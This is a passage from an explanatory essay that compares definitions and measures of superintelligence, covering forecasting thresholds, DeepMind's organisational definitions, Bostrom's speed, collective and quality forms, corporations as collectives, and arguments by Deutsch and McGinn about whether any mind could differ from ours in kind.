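The two SIAR wordings agree only when g = 2, meaning the best person is exactly 4 times as good as the median. Their order reverses in a field where the best person is only 20% better than the median. There, "2 doublings more" requires a machine 4.8 times as good as the median person, while the log-space version requires only 1.44 times. This difference, a factor of about 3.3, is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing power, but it is large for a definition meant to state the margin.

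A more serious problem is that "8 times as good" needs a unit. For AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they mean roughly the value of a researcher's labour. A company could at least estimate this value by asking how many ordinary researchers it would give up to keep its best one.

For diplomacy it is much harder to find a unit. Counting treaties would rank twenty fishing agreements above one that ended a war. Suppose instead that we give diplomats comparable negotiations and count how many end in agreement, with the median diplomat succeeding in 50% and the best in 90%. Using the log-space version, the machine's target depends on how we express the same results:

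- As a success rate, the best diplomat is 1.8 times as good as the median. The machine must be 1.8² = 3.24 times as good as the best, which means succeeding 292% of the time.
- As a failure rate, the best fails a fifth as often as the median. The machine must fail a twenty-fifth as often as the best, or 0.4% of the time.
- As odds, the best improves on the median's 1 to 1 by a factor of nine, reaching 9 to 1. The machine must reach 729 to 1, and so fail about 0.14% of the time.

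The success-rate target is impossible. The others are very demanding and may also be impossible, because in some negotiations no deal exists that both sides would accept. None of these units measures how good the agreement is, which is most of what people want from a diplomat.

The project's later definition avoids choosing a unit by measuring how rare an ability is. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, counts the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out a population is. On a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, and about one in 740 is more than three. To rate a machine, you imagine drawing endless further people from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths, and ask what fraction of them would be better than the machine. If s is the number of standard deviations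 above the median, the condition for ASI is

s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median))

ASI must be three times as far above the median as the best human. In a population of a million, the best person is typically about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so ASI would be about 14.3 above it. Roughly one person in 10⁴⁶ would have that ability, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

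The threshold depends on how many people practise the skill. In a company with 1,000 researchers, the best is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a SIAR would be about 9.3 above, a level that one person in 10²⁰ would reach. To keep the threshold from being easier in small professions, the project defines the "median professional" as the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, had trained for the job.

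Diplomacy is less of a problem here, because judges could perhaps agree on which of two diplomats is better without agreeing on how much better. But the difficulty returns above the human range. Nobody has met a one-in-10⁴⁶ diplomat, so guessing such a person's ability requires a scale of ability and an assumption that the bell curve continues far beyond any data. Human biology might not allow such a person.

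The same document defines a lower milestone that is easier to test. A top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the leading specialists in almost every kind of mental work. To qualify, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. The definition is unusual in specifying time, resources and a share of tasks. Someone could in principle run the trial, though it would leave out most in-person work. ASI has to do the same 95% of jobs at the much higher level, which no employer would know how to check.

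The project has also lowered one of its thresholds without changing the name. Since December 2025, a SAR has only had to make human researchers unnecessary, and no longer needs to be 30 times faster than the best researchers or 30 times more numerous. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland projected a SAR for July 2027, assuming that AI mastered research coding by that March. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, but this time they were using the lower threshold.

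Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and the forecasters calculated from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the most aggressive of their models in August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. SAR and TED-AI both fall short of what the project calls ASI, so calling this a forecast of "superintelligence by 2028" would be misleading.

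### Tens of thousands of experts with the tools of 2010

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (June 2026), compares ASI with organisations, because a group can usually do more than its best member and a machine that can copy itself is arguably a group too. It defines an AGI as a system that performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

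They make this concrete with an imaginary contest. Tens of thousands of experts, roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, work together on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources available in 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, the ASI would have no more than one year to outdo 300,000 years of expert work.

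The definition sets a date for the humans' technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. If the humans could always use the latest technology, each advance in AI would strengthen both sides. In the extreme case, they could build an ASI themselves and have it solve the problem, so no machine could beat them by much. Genewein and colleagues judge that people who started with the technology of 2010 could not build an ASI in ten years.

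They don't say whether the experts may improve their tools during the ten years. This matters because the real world started with the technology of 2010 and had AlphaFold 2, which largely solved protein shape prediction, by the end of 2020. The group might do the same if it may invent new chips and algorithms, but it almost certainly couldn't if its computers stay as they were in 2010. The experts are therefore much stronger opponents if they may improve their tools, especially on problems that suit machine learning.

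Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. The test is close to Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency and needs no fixed date. They set it aside partly because it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher if people who use AI can keep contributing long after the AI has overtaken any unaided group. In chess, for example, human partners were still useful for most of the twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. They also thought the name could mislead, because even if people could add nothing to the machine's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

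The definition specifies the comparison group, the tools and the time unit unusually clearly, but it omits cost and doesn't quantify "reliably". Genewein and colleagues accept some vagueness because they think of intelligence as a continuum, using the Legg-Hutter score (a formal measure of average performance over all computable tasks) as a guide. On that view, the exact boundary matters less than a clear distance between AGI and ASI. A machine that matched human experts in every area without surpassing them would fall between the two, though they concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

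Nobody will ever run the human side of the contest, and past human efforts are only a partial substitute. In 2026 OpenAI's systems proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, a question that generations of mathematicians had failed to settle. But tens of thousands of people never worked together on that one problem for a decade, so even this result doesn't show that the machine would have won.

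It isn't obvious whether this bar is higher than the AI Futures Project's. A machine 64 times as good as the best professional would do 64 top-professional years of work in a year, if work simply added up. Doing 300,000 years' worth would take about 4,700 copies that work well together. Keep the Future Human also describes a collective. Its "bare baseline" for superintelligence is a large number of AGIs, each more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

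### Better than any mixture of people

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, treats coordination as a separate ability. The paper presents an economic model of how people and AI systems form firms. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote all three DeepMind definitions discussed here.

Their example has two skills, coding and writing. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores 1 and 9. A firm's skill at each is the average of its members' scores, and its overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two averages, a kind of average that a low score pulls down sharply:

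coder alone: 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

coder and writer together: 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5

A machine that scores 3 for both skills has a competence of 3, which is higher than that of the coder or the writer alone. The coder and writer easily beat the machine as a team, but a test that compared it with one person at a time would not show this.

The coder and the writer are two points on a graph with one axis for each skill, and every mixture of them falls on the straight line between those points. With more kinds of people, the mixtures fill the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. This shape, called the convex hull, contains every average profile a human organisation could have.

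The paper requires an ASI to exceed every human at both skills, so it must score more than 9 for each. This is stricter than requiring a point outside the hull. A machine that scores 6 for both skills is outside the hull, and its competence of 6 beats the best human team's 5, but it isn't an ASI because the coder is still better at coding and the writer at writing. Exceeding every human at both skills is equivalent to beating every point in the hull on both axes, because an average can never be higher than its highest member. An ASI is therefore more competent than any human team, whatever balance of the two skills a job requires.

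The ASI must also be better at coordination than every human and cross a separate threshold. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as a firm grows. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members also spend more time in meetings and lose more information in handoffs. If c is the average coordination score of a firm's members, output per worker in the example peaks when the number of members is

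1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

At a coordination score of 0.75, which the coder and the writer share, the best firm size is 6. At 0.99 it is 174. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. The best human coordinators in the example score 0.97. An ASI has to be both "supercompetent", meaning it beats everyone at coding and writing, and "supercooperative", meaning it scores above 1.

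For coding and writing, this definition avoids the problem of units, because you only have to rank a machine against the best coder or writer to say which is better. The coordination threshold does need a measurement, but people can make it by checking whether output per copy keeps rising as more copies join. Today's systems appear to be well below the threshold. In tests that Imas and colleagues cite, adding agents to a team lowered its performance on sequential planning by 39–70%.

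For skills, however, the margin is zero, so a score of 9.01 is enough. The definition is also strict about breadth, because the machine would be disqualified if one person remained slightly better at a single skill, and the real list of skills is as open to dispute as any list of tasks. Averaging is also a simplification. In a real firm the coder can do all the coding, and colleagues can catch each other's mistakes, so a group may be better at a task than any of its members. A machine that only just beat the best individual might lose to such a group.

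In the model, some humans keep their jobs even after the machine passes all these thresholds, because it can be worth hiring people who are worse than the machine at everything if their wages are low enough. Imas and colleagues describe only where ASI begins, and don't model what happens to those jobs if ASI improves further.

### A Kardashev-style scale

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, applies the idea to AI. His Autonomous AI (AAI) scale runs from fixed office automation at AAI-0 to AGI at AAI-4 and superintelligence at AAI-5. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory, physical embodiment and economic output, and combines the scores into an index. A separate coefficient measures how much a system's ability grows per unit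 of resources it chooses to devote to improving itself.

The scale has more formulas than the other definitions, but they do little to identify superintelligence. Each axis has a lower anchor, such as a well-tuned language model, and an upper one, such as the performance of an expert team. Anything above the upper anchor scores 1, so a system slightly better than the experts would get the same score as one a million times better. Kardashev's energy scale can distinguish them. The index is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the axis scores together, so a system at or below the lower anchor on any weighted axis scores zero overall. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but has no robot body could therefore score zero, the same as a simple program.

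Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 agent will eventually become a superintelligence if it keeps improving fast enough, but the disagreement is over whether improvement would continue at that rate. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence also shifts. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper on the scale, describes AAI-4, the AGI level, as a behavioural analogue of "superintelligent" performance.

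### One machine under several definitions

Suppose a machine is 1% better than the best person at every cognitive task, works at human speed for a human wage, and coordinates with its copies exactly as well as the best human coordinators do with their colleagues. Morris and colleagues would call it an artificial superintelligence. Yudkowsky probably wouldn't, since 1% is hardly a significant margin. The AI Futures Project would call it a TED-AI if there were enough computing power to run it, but not an ASI. Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and ASI, and it would miss the coordination threshold set by Imas and colleagues. The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed would ban it.

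| Definition of superintelligence | Comparison group | Tasks | Margin | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | every human | all cognitive domains | "significant", or else optimal play | people can refute efficiency but never confirm it |
| Morris and colleagues | every human | most cognitive tasks, share not fixed | any lead | possible once testers agree on a task list |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | the best professional in each field | every cognitive task | "2x better": 16 times the best if the best is 8 times the median | needs a unit of skill for every task |
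| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | the best human | 95% of US remote jobs | twice the gap between best and median, in standard deviations | needs a guess about abilities nobody has |
| Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | virtually all | better results in about a tenth of the time | nobody can run the human side |
| Imas and colleagues | the best human at each ability | every ability in the model | any lead, plus a coordination threshold | rankings for skills, and output per copy for coordination |
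| Chojecki | humans in general | any task | any lead | scores stop rising at the upper anchor |
| Keep the Future Human | humanity's collective expertise | all domains | "far surpassing" | no procedure |

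## Faster, more numerous or better thinking

The definitions compared so far specify how far a machine must surpass people, but most don't specify in what way. Bostrom's 2014 book describes three. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, "but much faster", as EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* paraphrases him. A collective superintelligence, in the definition EA Forum takes from the book, consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system "across many very general domains". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*.

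Faster or more numerous minds are easy to imagine because they multiply something that already exists, but it is much harder to say what makes one mind qualitatively better than another. *Superintelligence 5*, an instalment of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster or better at the things they can do. The analogy is with the gap between people and other animals, or between most people and someone who lacks a particular mental ability.

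Bostrom thought the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can do straight away. Their "indirect reach" is the same, because each could eventually build the other two. For example, a fast mind could spend a century of its own time learning to design a better one. It is less clear how far one form can replace another without building it first.

### Speed, and a very fast dog

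The argument that machines could think faster starts with hardware. Neurons fire about 100 to 200 times a second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times a second. Signals travel along nerves at about 30 metres a second, and light travels ten million times as fast. Shane Legg uses this comparison to argue that human intelligence is nowhere near a natural ceiling. Bostrom's book describes components that run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. The two-million figure implies nerve signals at 150 metres a second, roughly the speed of the fastest fibres in the body.

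These ratios compare components, and they don't carry over to whole minds. In one tick a processor does a little arithmetic, whereas a neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and all the brain's neurons work at once. A chip that had to imitate them one after another would lose most of its advantage. To think ten million times faster than a person, a machine would need something like a separate circuit for every neuron. (How many operations the whole brain performs is a separate and much disputed question.)

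A human-equivalent mind running a million times faster would experience a year in 32 seconds, but it could not speed up anything outside itself. If an experiment required bacteria to grow for a day, the mind would wait more than 2,700 years of its own time for the result. Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits on any superintelligence, because an experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough has to run in real time. Speed therefore helps most in work such as mathematics and programming, and least in work that involves a lot of waiting. Vinge expected a mind that was merely fast to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

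Vinge did not expect a dog to gain any human insight from a thousand years of accelerated thinking, which would take just under nine hours at a million times normal speed. Ordinary dogs provide some evidence that he was right. Several hundred million are alive, so together they live several hundred million years every calendar year, and none has shown human insight. The comparison is imperfect because each dog starts again as a puppy, while the accelerated dog would keep its memories, though only in a dog's memory and without language or writing to build on.

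Humans 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but almost no mathematics, and their descendants developed calculus by accumulating knowledge over many lifetimes. Extra time therefore greatly helps a mind that can build on its own results but does little for one that can't, such as a dog's. A dog also couldn't use Bostrom's indirect reach, because it would never try to design a better mind. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagined only fast human minds, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about better ones.

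### What computers can do that brains can't

Speed is only one advantage a digital mind would have. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow as computers become more powerful. They don't sort the six by Bostrom's three forms, and some could fit under more than one.

| Advantage | What it allows | Form it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | reading several books in seconds | speed |
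| Internal processing speed | longer chains of reasoning in the same time, or more of them side by side | speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | keeping far more in mind at once than a person can | quality |
| Substrate independence | moving to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | speed |
| Lossless replication | copying, pausing and restoring a mind with all its memories | collective |
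| Sharing of experience | letting one copy learn directly from what others have done | collective |

Replication may be the advantage most foreign to human experience. Training a surgeon takes decades, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A hospital with one digital surgeon could have a thousand as soon as it had the computers to run them.

Genewein and colleagues also mention some disadvantages of digital machines. Analogue computing, which the brain partly relies on, could in principle use less energy. A copy sometimes can't learn how to act just from recordings of what another copy did. They also discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication has been good for human thought. People can exchange information only slowly, so they have to compress what they know into models and abstractions. A machine that can send everything may never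 need to do that, and so may never learn how. If Lawrence is right, faster communication could make a machine's thinking worse. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions, but it's unclear whether that is enough.

### Trading numbers for speed

*Superintelligence 5* concludes that a comparably fast single mind can generally do anything a collective can do, and at least as well. In its example, a person who thinks and types ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one. A group can use its numbers only if the task splits into parts, and its members have to spend time communicating.

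The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about processors in 1967. If a fraction s of a job must happen in sequence, n workers can finish the whole job sooner by a factor of at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of a job must be done sequentially, 10,000 workers can finish it just under ten times faster than one worker, and adding more workers can never bring the speedup to ten. A single worker who is 10,000 times faster speeds up the whole job by that factor, including the sequential part.

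One fast mind is a good substitute for many slower ones, because it can do each one's share of the work in turn without having to coordinate with others. But it may lack variety. Groups often succeed because their members know different things and make different mistakes. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times, though it would presumably bring the same blind spots to all of them. Copies of a single AI model have this problem too. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much such copies gain from working together, even if each starts with different instructions.

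Can numbers replace quality? A commenter on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* sees no reason why a sufficiently clever organisation of human-level minds couldn't emulate a greater one. In principle this is right, but it would be extremely slow. Bostrom's 1998 figures imply that a brain carries about 5 × 10¹⁶ signals a second. Suppose that eight billion people shared out the work of imitating one second of this by hand:

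5 × 10¹⁶ / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 million signals each

If everyone processed one signal a second without sleeping, humanity would need about 72 days and a complete wiring diagram of a person's brain to reproduce one second of that person's thought. Emulating a mind better than any human's would require the wiring diagram of a mind that nobody has ever seen.

A group that simply talks may not find the answer. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on machines that modestly exceed people, uses Einstein as an example. Physicists generally think that someone else would soon have found special relativity, because the experimental evidence was already there. No observation of the time required general relativity, and without Einstein the theory might have taken much longer. A million copies of Einstein would accomplish more than one, but the essay predicts diminishing returns, with many of them doing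 routine work or waiting for experiments.

Rough evidence suggests that adding scientists may not produce more major advances. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter called PhilGoetz reports counting the entries in four lists of significant advances and finding that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He estimates that the number of scientists grew by about as much, which would mean that thousands of times as many people produced about the same number of major advances. He blames the way science is organised, since scientists can read only a tiny share of what their colleagues write. Others in the discussion think the remaining problems are harder. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment was far harder than the last because researchers had already done the easy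 ones.

The count may also be misleading, because people who compile such lists tend to include a similar number of great discoveries from every generation, however many were made. Even so, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that doubling the number of minds doubles the results.

### Is a corporation already superintelligent?

Some writers think that collective superintelligence arrived long ago. *How to build a superintelligence* (2018) argues that groups of people are superintelligences, because they can reason and can do far more than any individual, and that people have been able to build them for about 100,000 years. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, but argued that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that already share the planet with people.

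There are good reasons for the comparison. AI Impacts points out that a large accounting firm can do more audits than any single accountant. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* adds that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are very good at steering the world towards what they prefer. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, so a firm's intelligence can grow as its software improves. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, had objected that organisations are not as versatile as people.

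In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that corporations are superintelligences, because how much a group can outperform its members depends on the task. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers, because thousands of people can work on different parts of it. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have entered its best Go player in a tournament, but the other employees could hardly have helped that player beat the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. An outsider can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, so companies are not "efficient" in his sense. They also have no basic speed advantage, since a thousand people thinking in parallel still think at human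 speed.

One of his examples is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World", tens of thousands of people who voted online on each move. Kasparov won, but it took him 62 moves and he found it very hard. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own. Several strong young players advised the crowd, and the participants analysed positions together between moves. Organisation therefore helped them a lot even in chess, though not enough to beat the best individual.

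Organisations can seem to think faster than they do. If somebody steals chewing gum from a branch of the American retailer Target, an employee may react at once, but *Superintelligence 5* observes that the company does no new thinking at that moment. It did any thinking about shoplifting earlier, when it developed its procedures, perhaps over months or years.

Humanity as a whole has a stronger claim to superintelligence than any company. It can in principle give any task that one person can do alone to the best person alive, so it need never do worse than any individual, and it does enormously better on tasks that divide well. But at chess or novel-writing it is only about as good as the player or novelist it chooses, so it doesn't greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. It also can't be a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires vastly outstripping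 every current cognitive system, because humanity is one of those systems. Today's humanity would probably qualify if it were compared instead with the few million people alive at the end of the last ice age.

Even if corporations did qualify, people might still have reason to worry about machines. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that fears about superintelligent AI really describe capitalism, which pursues money as relentlessly as the imagined AI pursues its own goal. Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that both belong to a wider class of non-human optimisers, and that neither need care about everything people value. But he argued that a fusion power plant would also resemble a star in many ways, and this doesn't make stars the real power plants or mean that engineers will never build one.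 Some of Alexander's commenters thought he had misread Chiang, whose subject was the danger of capitalism. Alexander's objection still applies to anyone who uses the resemblance to dismiss AI risk.

An organisation made of AI systems could avoid some of the problems that Yudkowsky describes. Human firms need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. The staff could also be copies of one system with the same goals. Genewein and colleagues think that if millions or billions of human-level AGIs each ran orders of magnitude faster than a person, it would be hard to deny that the group was an ASI, even though no member was cleverer than a human.

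### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

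The agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours. A single agent working continuously at the same rate would have taken about a century, finishing in about 2126. At 2,000 hours a year, the total is about 440 years of human working time, though nobody knows how an hour of an agent's work compares with an hour of a mathematician's.

This is the best evidence so far that a large collective of machines can outperform people at something very hard. But a collective superintelligence has to be far ahead across many general domains, and this collective worked in a field unusually well suited to large numbers of agents. A proof divides into smaller results that different agents can attempt at the same time. A failed attempt does no damage, and a computer can check each finished piece, so no agent has to rely on another's unchecked work. There are also no slow physical experiments to wait for, such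 as growing bacteria. Few other kinds of work have all these advantages. In the tests of sequential planning that Imas and colleagues cite, adding agents made teams perform worse.

It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed to the achievement. Each agent could read and write far faster than a person, and may have been a better mathematician than most people. A comparison could give 100 similar agents a year, which is almost the same total working time. If they also succeeded, the main benefit of using 10,000 agents was that they finished sooner.

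The credit for the underlying idea is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents' contribution was more to carry out a promising approach than to find one. In November he and Alpöge released a proof that blowup can happen with no outside force at all. They had a great deal of help from AI, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

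### Quality as taking fewer steps

Better thinking often means finding a shorter route. *Intermediate Superintelligence* illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour. A fly travelling at 15 miles an hour shuttles between their front wheels until they meet. How far does it fly?

You can add up the fly's trips. The first is 12 miles, and each one after that is a fifth as long as the one before:

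12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 12 × 5/4 = 15 miles

Or you can notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, and that in an hour the fly travels 15 miles. Both methods give the right answer, but the longer one requires a formula that many people don't know. When someone put the puzzle to the mathematician John von Neumann, he supposedly answered at once. The questioner assumed von Neumann had spotted the trick, but he said he had summed the series. If the story is true, he was fast enough that the choice of method didn't matter.

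In a large project, small differences of this kind multiply. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as needed, and who takes twice as long over each step, takes four times as long overall. If the work has ten levels of planning and each doubles the effort, it takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as long. A modest difference in skill can therefore determine whether someone ever finishes a difficult project.

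Human history suggests that small changes in a brain can have large effects. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* proposes a scale on which a flatworm scores 10, a chimpanzee 60, a "village idiot" 90, an average person 98 and Einstein 100. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is plausible. Evolution took a very long time to get from flatworms to people, while random variation in the same basic design produced the difference between an average person and Einstein. In 2009 Bostrom thought better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more than processing power and memory, although they are harder to predict.

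### The argument that nothing above us differs in kind

If quality is only a matter of taking fewer steps, a slower thinker should get to the same place eventually. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends a strong version of this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The argument has four parts:

1. A person with a pencil, and enough paper and time, can carry out any computation that any machine can.
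2. Thinking is computation, in human minds and in all others.
3. So a person with enough paper and time can carry out the thinking of any possible mind.
4. So no possible mind differs from ours in kind, and only speed and memory separate us from it.

The first premise is the most secure. In 1936 Alan Turing defined computation mathematically, using imaginary machines modelled on a clerk who follows rules and writes symbols on squared paper. He also proved that one of these machines can imitate any other if given a description of it. A clerk who never tires or makes a mistake could do the same, and could also imitate a quantum computer, though extremely slowly.

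The second premise is more contentious, but most people who expect machine superintelligence already accept it. Deutsch argued in 1985 that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, and a brain is a physical system. Genewein and colleagues mention a well-known dissenter, the physicist Roger Penrose, who suspects that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, human minds can do something that digital machines can't, which gives little support to the idea of machines far more intelligent than we are.

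The third step follows from these premises, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third. A home computer from the 1980s is also universal if someone attaches enough storage, so by the same reasoning it differs from Einstein only in speed and memory. That may be true in one sense, since with the right program it could perhaps simulate Einstein very slowly. But it doesn't have that program and can't write it. Universality guarantees that a machine can run any program it is given, not that it can come up with one.

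Deutsch supplies the missing claim with his view that people are "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that anyone could. Speed and memory do limit us, but we can extend both with computers. He thinks that dogs lack the ability to explain and that a superintelligence would have no more of it than we do, which is why the accelerated dog is no guide to our future. The best evidence for his claim is that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering have come to understand quantum mechanics. But a list of things people have understood would contain no failures even if some things were beyond us.

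### Following the rules without understanding

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a man in a room who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The rules refer only to the shapes of the characters. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. It also presents a problem for the fourth step of the universality argument, even for people who think Searle was wrong about computers.

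Suppose the rule book in Searle's Chinese room described the mind of a superintelligence, and a clerk worked through it for as long as it took. The clerk would end up writing down a brilliant answer, but might not know what it meant or why it was right. A common reply to Searle is that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the room and the rules. By the same reasoning, the clerk and the paper would together form a superintelligence, and the clerk would be a small part of it, as a neuron is a small part of a person.

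The clerk might come to understand the answer by studying it, just as a student who can't invent a proof can often follow it line by line and, after enough practice, may see why it works. If a medicine or an aircraft works, we have good reason to call its designer intelligent, even if the designer can't explain it to us. Some defenders of universality therefore seem to go too far when they say that an idea was never intelligent if an expert can't explain it to a patient learner in any amount of time.

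Some mathematical proofs can already be checked only by machine. In 2016 three computer scientists settled a question about colouring whole numbers with a proof of about 200 terabytes, which would take around 250,000 years to read at an ordinary speed. Every step is elementary, but nobody understands the whole proof the way people understand Euclid's proofs. It is mostly a very long list of cases and may contain no deeper idea for a better mind to grasp, so it doesn't refute Deutsch.

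### Ideas that may be closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some ideas are probably beyond the reach of human minds. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) he called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. A monkey can't form the concept of an electron, however long it lives. McGinn saw no reason to think human minds are the first without such limits.

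His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We learn about experience only by looking inward and about neurons only by examining brains, and he argued that neither method could give us the concept that connects the two. The explanation might be quite simple for a mind built differently, but more time or paper would not give us the concept we lack.

The main weakness of this argument is the comparison with monkeys. Monkeys have no mathematics or writing, and nobody can teach them to follow arbitrary rules. If those abilities are what allow a mind to keep extending its concepts, people have crossed a threshold that monkeys haven't, and the monkeys' limits are weak evidence about ours. Physicists also have many concepts, such as the electron, that come neither from introspection nor from simply looking at things.

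McGinn's position is also hard to test. Nobody can give an example of an idea that people can't grasp and show others that it is a good one. Centuries of failure to explain consciousness could mean that we can't understand the answer, that the problem is hard, or that we are asking the wrong question.

### What the pencil would cost

Even if McGinn is wrong, universality guarantees very little in practice. A clerk working at one step a second would need about 32 million years to complete the 10¹⁵ steps that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in one second. In 80 years of working day and night, the clerk would do as much as the computer does in 2.5 millionths of a second. Deutsch's argument allows people to use computers instead of pencils, but then the computer is doing the thinking, and the person still has to understand the result.

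Efficiency can matter even more than speed. Suppose a problem involves 100 yes-or-no choices and only one combination is right. Trying them all takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, which would take that computer 40 million years. Making it a million times faster would let it handle only 20 more choices in the same time, because each extra choice doubles the work. A method whose steps grow with the cube of the number of choices would need only a million steps, which a person with a pencil could finish in 12 days. Many problems have no known method this good, but where one exists, finding it is a greater advantage than being vastly faster. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where brute-force search fails and the gains came from programs that learned which moves were worth examining.

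"Quality" is therefore a separate way of improving a mind, since a faster clock or more copies will not necessarily produce a better method. A better method is still a gain in efficiency, because it reaches a result in fewer steps, and that is enough to explain every clear example of better thinking among people and machines. The gain can be so large that no realistic increase in speed or numbers can match it. A difference in kind would require ideas that people could not understand in any amount of time, and so far the only support for their existence is McGinn's conjecture. Better evidence might come from a machine whose theory of consciousness kept making correct predictions, but which nobody understood after decades of patient teaching.

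## Measures of intelligence that do not refer to humans

Most definitions of superintelligence compare a machine with people, so they become less informative the further ahead the machine gets. Daniel Fahrenheit also used a human reference, body temperature, as a fixed point for his thermometer. Physicists later adopted a scale that starts at absolute zero and works equally well for a human body and the inside of a star. Several researchers have tried to develop a similar scale for intelligence, which should be able to place a human, a current AI and a far greater mind on one axis.

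### The Legg-Hutter score

The best-known attempt is by Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they concluded that most of these definitions describe an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

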